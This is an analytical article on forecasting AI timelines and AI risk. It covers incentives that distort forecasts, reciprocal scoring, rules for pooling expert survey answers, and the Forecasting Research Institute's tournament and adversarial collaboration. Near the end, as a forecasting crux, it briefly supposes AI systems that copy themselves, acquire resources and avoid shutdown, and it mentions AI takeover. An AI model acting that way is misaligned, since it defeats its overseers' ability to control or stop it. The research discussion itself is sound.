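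The rankings do not show how many teams planned this, but some did. Staněk, who also competed, won the combined forecasting and investment contest. *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (Staněk, 2024) describes adjusting how similar the entry's returns were to those of its rivals, depending on its current rank. The runner-up in the combined contest also reported adjusting its risk to improve the chance of a prize.

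All this concerns portfolios, not probability forecasts. A portfolio's result over four weeks depends heavily on the direction of the market, so a team can stand out with one big bet. A forecasting score averages the results for 100 assets in every round, and extreme probabilities usually make it worse. Rank still affected at least one forecasting entry. The winner of the last quarter's forecasting prize submitted equal probabilities in the final month, which guaranteed a score of 0.16 for that month and protected a lead. Other teams may have exaggerated their probabilities in the hope of a prize, but this would look the same as ordinary overconfidence in their scores.

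### What AI forecasters stand to gain

Most of the evidence that incentives distort forecasts comes from economics and finance, so applying it to people who forecast AI is an inference. Incentives can also push forecasters either toward the consensus or away from it.

If someone forecasts human-level AI for 2045, other people will judge that forecast for many years before anyone can score it. It is unclear from theory how this affects the forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss one model in which people judged before the outcome is known act too cautiously, and another in which they exaggerate to appear talented.

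Researchers have better evidence that people forecast less accurately when they don't expect to be scored. In an online experiment in June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast figures such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices for the end of the month (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). Those who could win $100 for accuracy were more accurate than those whose prize was awarded at random. People who forecast AI progress care about the subject and may not need a prize to motivate them, but the experiment suggests that unscored forecasts deserve some suspicion.

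Even when forecasters are scored regularly, it takes about 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate ones from lucky ones, according to Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test*. Few people have answered that many questions about AI progress, so audiences must often judge forecasters of AI by reputation.

Concern for reputation could produce a different consensus in each community. A forecaster who says 2060 may seem out of touch among people who expect human-level AI within a few years, but might be embarrassed to say 2029 in a sceptical university department. If forecasters adjust to their audiences, they will agree with their colleagues more than their evidence warrants, and forecasts will differ too much between communities. This is plausible, but the studies of economists do not show that it happens among AI forecasters.

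Employers may matter too. In *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, Mitchell and Pearce found signs that independent forecasters on the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. Staff at AI companies might be similarly cautious about contradicting their employer. Some forecasters also want to influence what their audience does, a motive that Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, treat separately from reputation and competition. An executive seeking investment and a campaigner seeking regulation could both benefit if people believe that powerful AI will arrive soon.

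Attention can reward the most accurate forecaster, much as a prize does. The *Wall Street Journal* usually wrote about the winner of its forecasting contest, and Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that the public remembers who came first more easily than how large everyone's errors were. If only one or two people correctly name the year in which AI reaches some milestone, they may become famous, while a hundred people who were off by three years will not. A little-known forecaster therefore has a reason to choose an unusual date.

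Anonymity should weaken these motives, but it may not remove them. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite an analysis that found that economists in an anonymous survey faced incentives similar to those of economists in surveys that publish names.

Researchers could test for these effects with the method they have used on financial analysts. For shorter-term AI questions on LEAP or Metaculus, they could record the consensus before each new forecast and later compare the forecast with the outcome. If forecasts above the earlier consensus usually turn out too high, and those below it too low, forecasters are exaggerating their differences from the consensus or are overconfident. If outcomes are usually even further from the consensus in the same direction, forecasters are staying too close to it.

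### Paying people to predict one another

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for questions whose answers won't be known in time to score the forecasts, or will never be known. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two separate groups, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best guess at its median should also be a good guess at the truth.

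*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the method for forecasts of catastrophe, where its advantage is that the organiser can pay forecasters as soon as both groups have answered.

The payments do not guarantee effort. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Whichever answer they all give, none of them gains by changing it alone. But if two of them know that the third always does the careful modelling, they must do it too to match. The method therefore relies on forecasters with strong records who know that the others have them too.

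The 2021 experiment also tested reciprocal scoring. Some participants could win the prize for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, and others for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. The table gives each group's median score in standard deviations of the unscored group's results, and lower scores are better.

| Group | Main measure: central forecasts | Second measure: forecasts of the whole range |
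|---|---|---|
| Unscored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, scored against outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal and ordinary scoring did not differ significantly on the main measure (p = 0.40). On the second measure, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse (p = 0.03), producing about two-thirds as much improvement as ordinary scoring. These results are encouraging, but the questions resolved within a month, and superforecasters had a record of accuracy on such questions, whereas nobody has a comparable record on the arrival of human-level AI.

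A second study shows that groups of forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies very similarly (correlation 0.83). Their combined median forecast for 2020, without any new policy, was 280,000 deaths, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but about 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

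Agreement could also have come from shared sources. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that two teams might both find the best paper on a subject and repeat its results. They would score well under reciprocal scoring whether or not the paper was right.

Sempere (2022) objects in *Better scoring rules* that the method resembles a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by choosing the faces that other entrants will choose. This gives forecasters a reason to predict what most forecasters will think instead of what will happen. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the average difference was only about 15 percent.

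The growth example shows how serious the problem could become. The economist's best estimate is 3 percent, based on a public estimate of 2 percent and private evidence of 4. Other economists have seen the same public estimate, but the economist expects their private evidence to average 3 percent. If they report honestly, their average forecast should be about 2.5 percent, so reciprocal scoring rewards a forecast of 2.5. If the others reason in the same way, their average should be about 2.25, and each further round of this reasoning brings it closer to 2. The only stable answer is the public estimate of 2 percent, which reflects no one's private evidence. Karger and colleagues avoid this result in their mathematical argument for honest reporting by assuming that forecasters start with no shared information.

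Forecasters who also care about being right will not go that far. If they care equally about being right and matching the others, the economist will forecast about 2.7 percent.

Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find any useful evidence, so people have no reason to leave it out. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, they will all miss it only 0.5 percent of the time. But if each has a 0.1 percent chance, they will all miss it 95 percent of the time. An AI company employee who has seen the results of an unreleased model is in roughly that position, and would earn more by ignoring those results when forecasting.

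## How the rule for combining answers changes an AI forecast

Even if every forecaster reports honestly, someone has to combine their answers into one. The method matters a great deal for AI forecasts because the answers are so far apart. The best-known collection is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its most quoted result is a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. An analyst who chose different questions from the same survey could have reported 2040, 2057 or 2116 instead.

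The 2047 figure comes from the 2023 survey and is now out of date. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 edition, with advanced AI expected "sooner than we thought". The 2023 answers are still useful for comparing methods, because Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed them using different rules in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

### From three answers to a curve

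For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability. A randomly chosen half estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. Their median answers for machines outperforming people at every task were 5, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated the probability that AI would reach a milestone within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

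Three points do not give a probability for every year, so Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers. They used the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable numbers, and chose the curve with the smallest squared differences from the respondent's three probabilities. They then took the mean of all the curves for each year. The headline date is the year in which this mean curve reaches 50 percent.

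A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that the fit was extremely poor for more than 15 percent of the responses. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98 percent, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 5,000 to 1. This adds little to the squared error, because the gap between 90 and 99.98 percent counts about the same as the gap between 50 and 60.

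Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the pooled curve barely changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and averaging probabilities dilutes the bad ones. If one curve in a hundred is ten percentage points too high, the mean is only a tenth of a percentage point too high. The choice of fitted curve would matter more under a rule that averages odds, because raising a probability from 90% to 99.98% raises the odds from 9:1 to about 5,000:1.

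### Which answers count

The two ways of asking gave very different dates. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years forecast a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 17 years, by 2040. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities forecast the same chance within 34 years, by 2057. Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random, so differences of opinion between the two groups cannot explain the gap. The published date of 2047 combines the answers from both formats.

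Whether a survey asks about tasks or occupations matters even more. The 2023 survey's date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than its date for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They note that respondents to the occupations question had first considered four particular jobs and then named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have drawn their attention to obstacles. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

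Adamczewski treated the two questions as different wordings of one question and combined the answers. Because 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations, Adamczewski resampled the occupation answers to give both questions equal weight.

| Answers and rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
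| Both, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The middle date for occupations is 2110 in Adamczewski's recalculation, slightly earlier than the published 2116. In the last row, the pooled curve reaches 80 percent earlier than either of the others. The switch from the mean to the median made the date earlier. Pooling the two sets of answers could not have done this alone, because the mean of two curves always reaches 80 percent between the years in which each of them does.

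Combining the questions is hard to defend if respondents were thinking of two different events. Adamczewski's practical reason for doing it is that people will remember one date whatever the researchers publish, and that they have been choosing the earlier one. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the tasks date, and one gave both.

Comparing editions avoids some of this trouble because the questions have stayed almost identical, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Between 2022 and 2023, the tasks date moved from 2060 to 2047 and the occupations date from 2164 to 2116. Researchers' expectations clearly moved earlier, even though neither question gives a trustworthy date. The 13-year shift in the tasks date is still smaller than the 17-year gap between the two ways of asking for it.

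Quoting only the date from a forecast can also leave out the condition attached to it. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 75 percent chance by 2065. The overall probability by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s, assuming it rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065.

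### Averaging the curves or taking the middle one

Suppose three experts are each certain of the year in which AI will reach a milestone, but one says 2030, another 2060 and the third 2150. The mean of their probability curves gives a 33 percent chance that AI will reach it by 2030, 67 percent by 2060 and 100 percent by 2150. The median curve jumps from 0 to 100 percent in 2060. The mean therefore turns the experts' disagreement into uncertainty about the date, while the median shows no uncertainty even though their dates span 120 years.

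Real respondents are less certain than this, but the effect is similar. For all six milestones on which Adamczewski compared the rules, the median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it, so the median gave a narrower range of dates.

The median can also be unstable when forecasts split into two groups. Adamczewski found that the probabilities people gave for the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100 percent. If 51 of 100 people say 1 percent and 49 say 99 percent, the median is 1 percent. If two people switch from 1 to 99 percent, the median becomes 99 percent, while the mean moves only from 49 to 51 percent.

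The main advantage of the median is that a few absurdly large answers barely affect it. This matters when an analyst combines the years that people name instead of the probabilities they give for each year. In the 2023 survey, the mean number of years until a 50 percent chance of automating all occupations was 784,000, a useless figure produced by a few huge answers, while the median was 70. The median also gives the same pooled curve whether the analyst combines years or probabilities. Adamczewski prefers it for this reason, though with "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean.

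On questions with known answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is stronger evidence for combining forecasts than for choosing the median over other rules.

Analysts can show how much the respondents disagreed, whichever rule they use. In Adamczewski's combined results, a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1 percent chance of full automation by 2048, and a quarter gave more than 60 percent. The shaded band around the published curve is far narrower than this spread because it shows only how precisely the survey measured the mean. Grace and colleagues warn that the band became thinner in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because researchers agreed more. Adamczewski suggests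 quoting two dates instead of one, for example by saying that full automation is unlikely (20 percent) by 2048 but probable (80 percent) by 2103.

### Averaging odds

When probabilities are small, the rule for combining them can make a forecast several times higher or lower. In a study of people who disagreed about AI risk, one group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the other at 0.12 percent. The arithmetic mean of the two is about 10.1 percent.

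The geometric mean of odds works with ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20 percent is odds of 0.25 and 0.12 percent is odds of about 0.0012. With two forecasts, the analyst multiplies the odds and takes the square root:

pooled odds = √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

Odds of 0.0173 correspond to a probability of 0.0173 divided by 1.0173, or about 1.7 percent. To combine n forecasts, the analyst multiplies their odds and takes the nth root.

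The median of two numbers is usually defined as their midpoint, so the median of the two groups' figures is also 10.1 percent. If the analyst pools individuals instead, and everyone gives their own group's figure, the median is the figure of the larger group.

If the sceptics give even lower probabilities, the arithmetic mean barely changes, as Adamczewski points out in a similar example, but the geometric mean of odds falls sharply.

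| Sceptics' forecast, if the other group says 20% | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 0 |

The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to differences between very small probabilities. This is useful if someone who answers 0.012 percent has good reason to be ten times less worried than someone who answers 0.12 percent. But if people choose tiny numbers carelessly, those numbers can dominate the forecast. With the geometric mean, a single answer of exactly zero makes the pooled forecast zero, however many people disagree.

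The rules also rest on different assumptions about why the groups disagree. An analyst who thinks one group is right, but has no idea which, should use the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both groups are judging the same evidence with random errors, and are as likely to make the odds ten times too high as ten times too low. If the groups have different views of how AI will develop, the arithmetic mean is easier to defend, but an analyst who weights them equally is claiming that each view is equally likely to be right, and has to justify that claim.

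An argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose both groups learn something that doubles the odds of catastrophe. Pooling their revised forecasts gives 3.3 percent, the same as doubling the odds of the original pooled forecast. With the arithmetic mean, pooling the revised forecasts gives 16.8 percent, but doubling the odds of the original pooled forecast gives 18.3 percent.

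Adamczewski could not apply the rule directly to the 2023 survey, because many researchers answered 0 or 100 percent. When both answers occur for the same year, the pooled odds are undefined. An analyst can avoid this by raising very low probabilities to a floor and lowering very high ones to a ceiling, but the result then depends largely on the limits chosen. With limits of about 10 and 90 percent, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the arithmetic mean. Using the arithmetic mean is therefore like treating anyone who is more than 90 percent sure as only 90 percent sure. That seems too strict to Adamczewski, since the survey asked people when an event would become 10 or 90 percent likely.

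### Making the pooled forecast more extreme

Neither kind of averaging accounts for information that only one forecaster has. Suppose rain and no rain had seemed equally likely at first, and the four colleagues had each reached a 70 percent chance of rain from separate, independent evidence instead of the same weather app. Each colleague's evidence would then multiply the odds of rain by 7/3. Together, the four pieces of evidence would raise the odds to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a 97 percent chance.

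Extremizing corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50 percent:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)ᵃ

For the four colleagues, the right value of a is 4 if their evidence is independent and 1 if they all used the app. Most groups fall in between. An analyst who uses 4 when the colleagues had only the app gets a Brier score of 0.94 if the day stays dry, which is worse than the 0.49 they would get by using 1.

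In 2014, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons why averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50 percent. First, each forecaster allows for their own ignorance, even though the group as a whole knows more. Second, random errors near the ends of the scale mostly go towards the middle. Someone who would say 95 percent on reflection may carelessly say 75, but cannot say 115. These errors shift the mean but not the median, so a median needs less extremizing (moving towards 0 or 100 percent).

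Analysts can estimate the power from past questions, as they did with the Good Judgment Project's forecasts of geopolitical events, but they have no comparable set of questions for AI timelines. AI forecasters also draw on many of the same benchmarks and trend lines. Because their evidence overlaps, the right power is probably closer to 1.

Extremizing a timeline would not change its most quoted number, the date by which the milestone has a 50 percent chance of arriving, because a probability of 50 percent stays at 50 percent. It would only narrow the range of dates around it, but this could add a lot of confidence based only on a formula. In the 2023 tasks forecast, the milestone has a 60 percent chance of arriving between 2031 and 2110. Squaring the odds of arrival by each date would increase this to 88 percent.

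For rare events, the usual extremizing formula can move the forecast the wrong way. Suppose an event starts with a 1 percent chance, and two experts with independent evidence each raise it to 10 percent. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so combining both gives odds of (1/99) × 11 × 11, or a 55 percent chance. But raising their pooled odds to the power of 2 lowers the forecast from 10 percent to 1.2 percent, because the formula moves forecasts away from 50 percent instead of away from the 1 percent starting point. Anyone extremizing a forecast of AI catastrophe therefore needs to know what the forecasters would have believed without their private evidence, and people who disagree about AI risk are likely to disagree about that starting point too.

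### Asking people to predict the others

An analyst can learn more about who knows what by asking people to predict each other's answers. Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed one such method in 2017, the "surprisingly popular" rule. Everyone answers a question and estimates how many others will give each answer. The analyst then chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if most people gave a different one.

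The best-known example of the rule is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to say yes. Suppose 65 percent say yes, while the average prediction is that 75 percent will. "No" then gets 35 percent of the answers, more than the predicted 25 percent, so the rule selects it.

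Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions. It made about 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. But in the capitals questions, some people knew both the answer and the mistake others would make. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about when human-level AI will arrive. The rule also selects an answer instead of producing a probability, so it would not give a timeline by itself.

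Palley and Soll's 2019 method, called pivoting, works with numbers. Its simplest version is:

pooled forecast = average forecast + (average forecast − average guess at the others' forecasts)

Forecasters' guesses at the average forecast lean towards the information they all share, so moving the average away from those guesses reduces the weight on that information. Take the ten forecasters who shared a public report indicating 2040 and whose private evidence indicated 2030 on average. Their average forecast was 2035. Each knows that the others have read the report but has only their own forecast as a guide to the others' private evidence. Their guesses at the average forecast therefore average 2037.5, which is 2.5 years too late. Pivoting subtracts this gap from 2035 to give 2032.5, which is closer to the 2031 that equal weight on every piece of evidence would give. The expected squared error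 falls from 0.275 to 0.119, against a minimum of 0.091.

Palley and Soll tested this in one experiment where they controlled what people shared and two with real-world questions. The simple version significantly outperformed the plain average.

Pivoting fails if people misjudge what their colleagues think. Suppose AI researchers forecast 2035 on average, but wrongly guess that their colleagues' average is 2060. Pivoting would then give 2010. When opinion in a field changes quickly, as it did among AI researchers between 2022 and 2023, researchers may well have an outdated idea of what their colleagues think.

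Nobody appears to have published a test of either method on AI timelines. LEAP has come close by asking panelists what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. But these methods can use predictions of others' answers only alongside each person's own forecast. Such predictions are also easy to misread. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute reported the predicted percentages as probabilities, including a "23% chance" of rapid progress.

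The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" can be very different from the chance that most of the panel will choose it. If a panelist is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate", the expected share is 23 percent, but the chance of a majority for "rapid" is zero. If the panelist thinks there is a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and otherwise nobody will, both figures are 23 percent.

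### Weighting forecasters by past accuracy

Giving more weight to more accurate forecasters can improve the combined forecast only slightly, even with good records of their accuracy. The two forecasters discussed earlier had independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, and their simple average had an error variance of 0.625. The best possible weights, 60 percent on the more accurate forecaster and 40 percent on the other, reduce it only to 0.6. If an analyst relying on a short record mistakenly reverses those weights, the variance rises from 0.625 to 0.7, an increase three times as large as the reduction from the best weights.

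Forecasters' track records mostly concern questions other than AI timelines, and different records support different weights. 80,000 Hours compared the years by which five groups gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving, in forecasts made between 2022 and January 2025. The dates were 2026 for leaders of AI companies, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for Samotsvety, about 2032 for published AI researchers and 2047 for the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Weighting the groups equally gives 2032. An analyst who values a record of forecasting political events might give the tournament's superforecasters half of the total weight, which gives about 2038. Another might get 2028 or 2029 by dropping them because they answered before ChatGPT was released and had already been wrong about the growth of computing power used to train AI.

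Accuracy on recent AI questions, which seem a fairer basis for the weights, has so far differed little between forecasters who disagree about AI's long-term future. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted the year's developments slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Near-term accuracy has also had little connection with beliefs about AI risk. Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about their consequences, since, as Epoch AI notes, better scores may not lead to wider effects on society. Weighting the people in Epoch AI's comparison by their accuracy on 2025 would therefore probably have barely changed their pooled AGI date.

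## What happened when AI forecasters debated

We cannot settle how dangerous AI is by averaging forecasts or comparing track records, but forecasters who disagree might settle it among themselves by exchanging evidence and arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the two closest tests of this. In 2022, it paid superforecasters and experts to debate the risks from AI and other threats for four months. In 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and asked them to work out why. In both projects, the two sides still disagreed widely at the end.

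### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament, known as the XPT, had 169 participants. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They estimated the chance that each threat would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the chance that it would kill at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. They also answered shorter-term questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run.

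Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers combined these into mixed teams, and finally each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. At every stage, participants could revise their forecasts and had to explain them. Their explanations came to more than five million words.

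The organisers set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, and gave cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. Since a bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate participants, they gave an unpaid forecast for that year and could earn money separately through reciprocal scoring. The published figures for 2100 are mainly the unpaid forecasts.

At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2 and 12 percent. But both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other causes outside human control at about 0.004 percent.

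### How far the forecasts moved

In the private first stage, the median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 had been 0.5 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among AI experts. Both medians then fell. The superforecasters moved away from the experts, but the experts' median fell by more, so the gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The experts' median went from 12 times the superforecasters' to 8 times.

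The average of the two medians would have fallen from 3.25 to 1.69 percent, almost entirely because the experts' median fell. If the experts were right to become less worried, the debate may have improved the pooled forecast considerably, but nobody can check this.

It is also unclear whether the debate caused the change. Karger suggests that news of growing attention to AI safety may have reassured the experts, and the organisers had no comparison group that revised its forecasts without meeting the other side. The narrowing was statistically significant at the 5 percent level only if the forecasts were independent, which is doubtful because teammates had been reading each other's arguments for months.

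Dropout makes the movement even harder to interpret. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts dropout at 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters. Suppose five experts say 1, 3, 6, 10 and 20 percent. If the two most worried leave and the analyst counts only those who remain, the median falls from 6 to 3 percent without anyone changing their mind. Karger considers dropout a big problem for measuring changes in belief, but not for the final figures, because the people who left probably wouldn't have moved much.

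Hadshar also reports how the spread of individual forecasts within each group, measured by the standard deviation, changed on two questions about AI timelines. The first was when a single AI system would pass a set of demanding tests, and the second was how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by various years that AGI exists. Among superforecasters, the spread fell by 38 percent on the first question and 42 percent on the second. Among AI experts, it rose by 35 percent and 207 percent.

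The experts' figures mean little, because only nine experts answered the question about the tests and only five answered the one about Bostrom. If five people forecast 40, 45, 46, 50 and 55 percent, and the first changes to 12 percent, the standard deviation triples. About 30 superforecasters answered each question, so their convergence is better evidence. The superforecasters may have learned from one another's evidence, or they may just have moved towards their group's average, which would not have made the pooled forecast more accurate.

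### The adversarial collaboration

Critics of the tournament thought the participants had spread their effort over too many dangers to engage properly with any one. The institute therefore followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It dealt only with AI and ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the project in a summary of its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given very low forecasts of AI risk in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and takes a strong interest in AI risk. Everyone read background material and argued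 online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year.

| Project and outcome by 2100 | Less worried group | More worried group | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
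|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI-caused extinction, start | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 | 12 |
| Tournament, AI-caused extinction, end | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |
| Collaboration, AI existential catastrophe, start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 250 |
| Collaboration, AI existential catastrophe, end | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |

The concerned group moved about a fifth of the way towards the sceptics, who hardly moved at all. The debate explains only part of that shift. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

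### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance, but said such a finding would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one. The institute calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5 percent.

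There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose two people agree that some event has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. One gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and would change this to 5 percent if the event happened and 30 percent if it did not. The other gives 1 percent, and would change this to 3 percent if the event happened and 0.5 percent if it did not. The gap between them is now 24 percentage points. It would shrink to 2 points if the event happened and grow to 29.5 if it did not, and the average of these two gaps, weighted by their probabilities, is still 24.

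A consistent forecaster's later forecasts must average out to the present one, so two people can expect the answer to a question to narrow their disagreement only if they disagree about what the answer will be. In the tournament, people with very different views of AI risk had given surprisingly similar short-term forecasts, so near-term events could settle little of their disagreement.

The 5 percent figure is for one question at a time. Several answers that pointed the same way might change people's minds much more, but the institute could not ask about every combination of answers, since 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion. The calculation also relies on people knowing how they would react to news, and Karger knows of no good data on whether they do.

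The two groups were often uncertain about different things. The concerned participants cared most about research into alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics looked for evidence of lethal new technologies or of an AI system seeking power. Evidence that reassured or alarmed one group might therefore not sway the other. Faster economic growth from AI, which people in the public debate often treat as a sign of what is coming, was not a strong crux for either group.

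### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause at least one of these was 30 percent, and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Both groups also thought it very likely (90 and 88 percent) that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100.

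Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics in this project often expected AI to become dangerous slowly, and many considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

The thousand-year question changed both the period and the harm, so it is unclear from that question alone how much each contributed to the agreement. The institute had also asked about the chance that more than 60 percent of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group said 32 percent and the sceptics 1 percent. Asking about a less extreme disaster narrowed the ratio between the groups' forecasts but left a gap of 31 percentage points, so the longer period probably accounts for much of the agreement.

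Definitions may have hidden other disagreements. In a comment on the summary, one reader argued that most AI takeovers would not count as existential catastrophes under the institute's definition, because the economy could grow and many people could survive after humans lost control. The reader estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI takeover. Participants who had such outcomes in mind would have given a lower probability of existential catastrophe than their worry suggests.

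### Why the two sides stayed apart

The simplest explanation is that people did not try hard enough. Tournament participants' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement are some evidence for this. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback. By then they had forgotten most of the details, and their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another said they had never had a comment-thread conversation that changed both people's minds, and kept wanting to arrange a call. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

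The collaboration partly tested this explanation. Its participants concentrated on one subject, spoke to each other and could summarise the other side's case well, but they barely changed their forecasts. Lack of effort therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although the concerned participants put in less than half as many hours as the sceptics.

But the collaboration was also a harder test, because its organisers had chosen people who disagreed. The sceptics had already spent months in the tournament without becoming worried. A participant commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary that failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters would be much stronger evidence against an argument than failing to convince those chosen because they rejected it.

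Such persistence also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, when scientists were asked whether their own collaborations had changed either side's beliefs, about 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Few abandoned their original theory, though many better understood when it held.

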